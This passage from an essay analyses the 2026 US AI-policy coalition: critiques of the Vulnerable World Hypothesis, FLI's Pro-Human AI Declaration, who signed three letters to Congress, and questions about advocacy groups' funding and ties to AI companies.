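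Other replies question the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep advancing. The first point is not very reassuring if the weapon is easy enough to make, given the figure of 80 people. The second is more promising because it leads to Bostrom's first option, limiting dangerous research. Those limits would need enforcement too, but against laboratories and companies instead of the whole population.

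Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, warns against relying too much on government and doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction. That doubt is harder to defend now that AI can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks at little cost, though a cyberattack still falls far short of ending civilisation.

*Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (Ćirković 2025) accepts that the hypothesis deserves serious study but looks for gentler remedies. One is to map possible technologies so that dangerous ones can be identified in advance. Another is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world. The title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to political violence and later invites aliens to conquer the Earth. If repression produces people like her, surveillance could create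 some of the danger it is meant to prevent.

The catastrophic-risk groups in the American AI coalition mostly want rules for a small number of developers and very large data centres, and none has asked for anything like Bostrom's wearable cameras. They could even argue that such rules are the way to avoid mass surveillance. Once a model that can help design a deadly virus runs on a home computer, controlling its developer achieves little, and officials may want to monitor everyone who owns a computer. Groups that defend openly released models on civil-liberties grounds have good reason to take this possibility seriously.

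But the coup argument applies to the regulator too. An AI system that watched a whole population for signs of terrorism would be just as good at finding opponents of the government. Someone who fears catastrophe has to weigh both dangers, so they can't treat central power as the safe choice. The power to stop a model differs from the power to use one. An official who can only suspend a model could abuse that power to harm a company, as Anthropic's supporters feared in 2026, but couldn't use it to run a police state.

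### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early 2026, FLI tried to put the common ground in writing. After workshops that included a trial meeting in Manhattan, it gathered about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that guests didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen companies dominate such meetings before. In 2017, by contrast, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all backed FLI's principles for AI research.

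FLI published the result on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) counts 33 principles, while Dawn reported 34, perhaps because a draft listed one of them twice. FLI wrote the preamble itself. According to Nguyen, 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because FLI chose the guests and signatories had to agree only with the "spirit" of the principles.

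The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) devotes one of its five parts to concentrated power and another to liberty.

| Subject | What the declaration asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company power | No AI monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight | Whether to break companies up or regulate them |
| Political power | Democratic support for major changes, instead of "unilateral corporate or government decree" | Who decides in an emergency |
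| Free expression | AI must not curtail speech, religious practice or association | Whether compulsory labels and tests could themselves restrict speech |
| Personal data | Rights to see, correct and delete it, even from training data | Whether police may buy it or search it without a warrant |
| Dangerous AI | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and overseers who can prohibit systems | Who the overseers are and how a company could appeal |

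The privacy principles include a right to delete what an AI system has inferred about someone, which would go beyond most existing law. But they don't mention warrants, data brokers or intelligence agencies. Two weeks later FLI signed the letter asking Congress to close the data broker loophole, so it was evidently willing to be more specific about surveillance than it had been in its own declaration.

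Among the catastrophic-risk groups, FLI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI and Pause AI endorsed the declaration. So did the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the education fund of Demand Progress and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Individual supporters included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and David Krueger and Deger Turan, who both helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

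The ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT, the Brennan Center and AI Now are not on the list. The closest organisations on it are Protect Democracy, which works against abuses of government power, and Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, signed as an individual.

At least some of the missing groups seem to have been approached, since FLI's page for the New Orleans meeting lists the ACLU's head of analytics and the director of EPIC's programme on AI and human rights as participants. Neither organisation has explained why it didn't sign, but there are some possible reasons in the text. A free-speech lawyer might object to compulsory labels on AI-made content. AI Now regards much of the talk about superintelligence as a sales pitch, so it would find it awkward to demand a ban. The Brennan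 Center was fighting President Trump's use of emergency powers and may not have wanted its name beside Bannon's, though this did not deter Protect Democracy.

CDT and EPIC supported the People's AI Action Plan, AI Now's July 2025 statement on corporate power, but none of the main catastrophic-risk groups did. At least ten of the plan's supporters, including Public Citizen and TechEquity, later endorsed FLI's declaration. Fear of concentrated power thus produced two coalitions, connected mainly by consumer, labour and technology-accountability groups.

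The public seems to like the declaration's ideas. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits widely, while 16% thought concentration was natural and that policy shouldn't punish size. Given two overall visions, 80% chose the one close to the declaration, which combined human control, child protection, privacy and legal accountability, over fast progress without "heavy rules". Respondents did not have to choose between privacy and safety, so the poll doesn't show what they would accept if the two conflicted.

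### Who signed the three letters of 2026

Joint letters to Congress show more clearly how the groups combine on particular policies. Three from 2026 concerned surveillance (19 March), federal preemption (18 June) and safety standards for advanced AI (16 September). The September letter had only 20 organisational signatories, so it is easy to check whether each also signed the other two, which had longer lists.

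Three of the 20 signed all three letters: the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause and Demand Progress. Another three had also signed in March (Encode, FLI and Public Knowledge), and another five in June (Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, the Economic Security Project, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project). The other nine signed only the September letter. These counts treat an organisation and its lobbying arm as one. If they were counted separately, Demand Progress would not be a March signatory, because it used its lobbying arm in June and September but not in March.

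| Organisation | Pro-Human declaration | Surveillance, March | Preemption, June | Safety standards, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU, EPIC, CDT, Brennan Center | No | Yes | No | No |
| EFF | No | No | No | No |
| AI Now | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLI, Encode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
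| CAIS, Secure AI Project | No | No | No | Yes |
| Common Cause, Demand Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public Knowledge | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of September's 20 signatories, six (30%) had signed in March, eight (40%) had signed in June, and half had endorsed the declaration. An overlap of six or eight is normal for letters of this kind. About 36 of the 133 organisations on the March list (27%) also signed the June letter, even though Demand Progress organised both.

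Of the three organisations that signed everything, one is a young catastrophic-risk group and two are broad progressive groups that belong to neither the civil-liberties nor the catastrophic-risk community. The two communities overlapped most on surveillance, where the remedy was to limit the government, and least on the letter that asked for a stronger government.

### Why a missing name is not a "no"

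The missing signatures of the ACLU, EPIC, CDT and the Brennan Center do not show that they opposed safety standards. The ACLU, FLI and Encode did not sign the June letter either, yet all three shared a central demand of it. The ACLU publicly criticised the same draft law for threatening state protections, and in September FLI and Encode asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

An organisation may be missing from a letter for many ordinary reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the September letter, and an organiser usually starts with the groups it already knows. Some organisations prefer to write their own letters, as EFF often does. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so many use a separate lobbying arm for letters about legislation, and approval can take extra time. An organisation may also agree with most of a letter but not sign it because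 of one sentence.

Describing a group as opposed to a proposal requires evidence, such as a statement against it, testimony or a rival letter. The four civil-liberties groups do not seem to have produced any against the September demands. The text and the groups' past positions suggest that the lack of a court-review clause gave them a reason to hesitate. The organisers could test this directly by adding such a clause and inviting the groups again to sign.

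### Money and closeness to AI companies

The alliance also suffers from doubts about its members' independence. *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (Ngo, 2024) describes the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking". Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, means that the community tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a great deal of money, places people in governments and companies, recruits students and tries to stop the release of some models and research.

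Every advocacy group seeks power to some extent. Ngo thinks the AI safety community does so more because it feels great urgency, cares mainly about results and consists mostly of elites with similar motives. Outsiders can't easily check those motives, so they judge the community by how much power it gains. Ngo lists criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of closed models among the consequences, and recommends informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power. The Pro-Human declaration follows this advice fairly closely.

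The AI safety community's closeness to AI companies is an even greater problem for an alliance against those companies. Ngo notes that people concerned about AI safety helped found three of the leading laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of FLI, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a seat on its board. These decisions may have made the companies more careful, but to AI Now they look like help for businesses whose power it wants to reduce.

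Civil-liberties groups have ties to AI companies too. CDT takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and EFF, CDT and the ACLU defended Anthropic in court. A better test of independence is whether a group opposes a company when their interests conflict. FLI has distanced itself considerably from the industry since 2017. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre told Nguyen that former colleagues now run companies that are racing one another, under a government that wants them unrestrained. Encode opposed OpenAI's restructuring and received a subpoena in response.

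Money also affects who sets the agenda within the coalition. FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, had a budget of up to $8 million, more than twice EPIC's entire income in 2024. FLI also organised the New Orleans meeting, wrote the preamble and published the poll. A smaller privacy group that joins such a campaign may reasonably wonder how much influence it will have over the message. Omidyar Network could help connect the two sides, since it has funded AI Now and its chief executive endorsed the declaration.

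Humans First, which endorsed the declaration, shows how suspicion about origins can hurt a new alliance. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church for people on the left and right who distrusted the AI industry. One organiser was Jeremy Ornstein, whom FLI's New Orleans page lists as a movement strategist at CAIS. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting David Sacks, a leading architect of the White House's AI policy, called the group "a censorship power play" online.

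A month later, Humans First became a conservative organisation with an "America First" AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The article traces the group's origins to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on catastrophic risk. Humans First had tried to unite left and right rather than civil-liberties and catastrophic-risk groups, but it still had to win the trust of people who suspected a hidden sponsor. Sacks's attack appealed directly to the fear of concentrated power on which the declaration was built.
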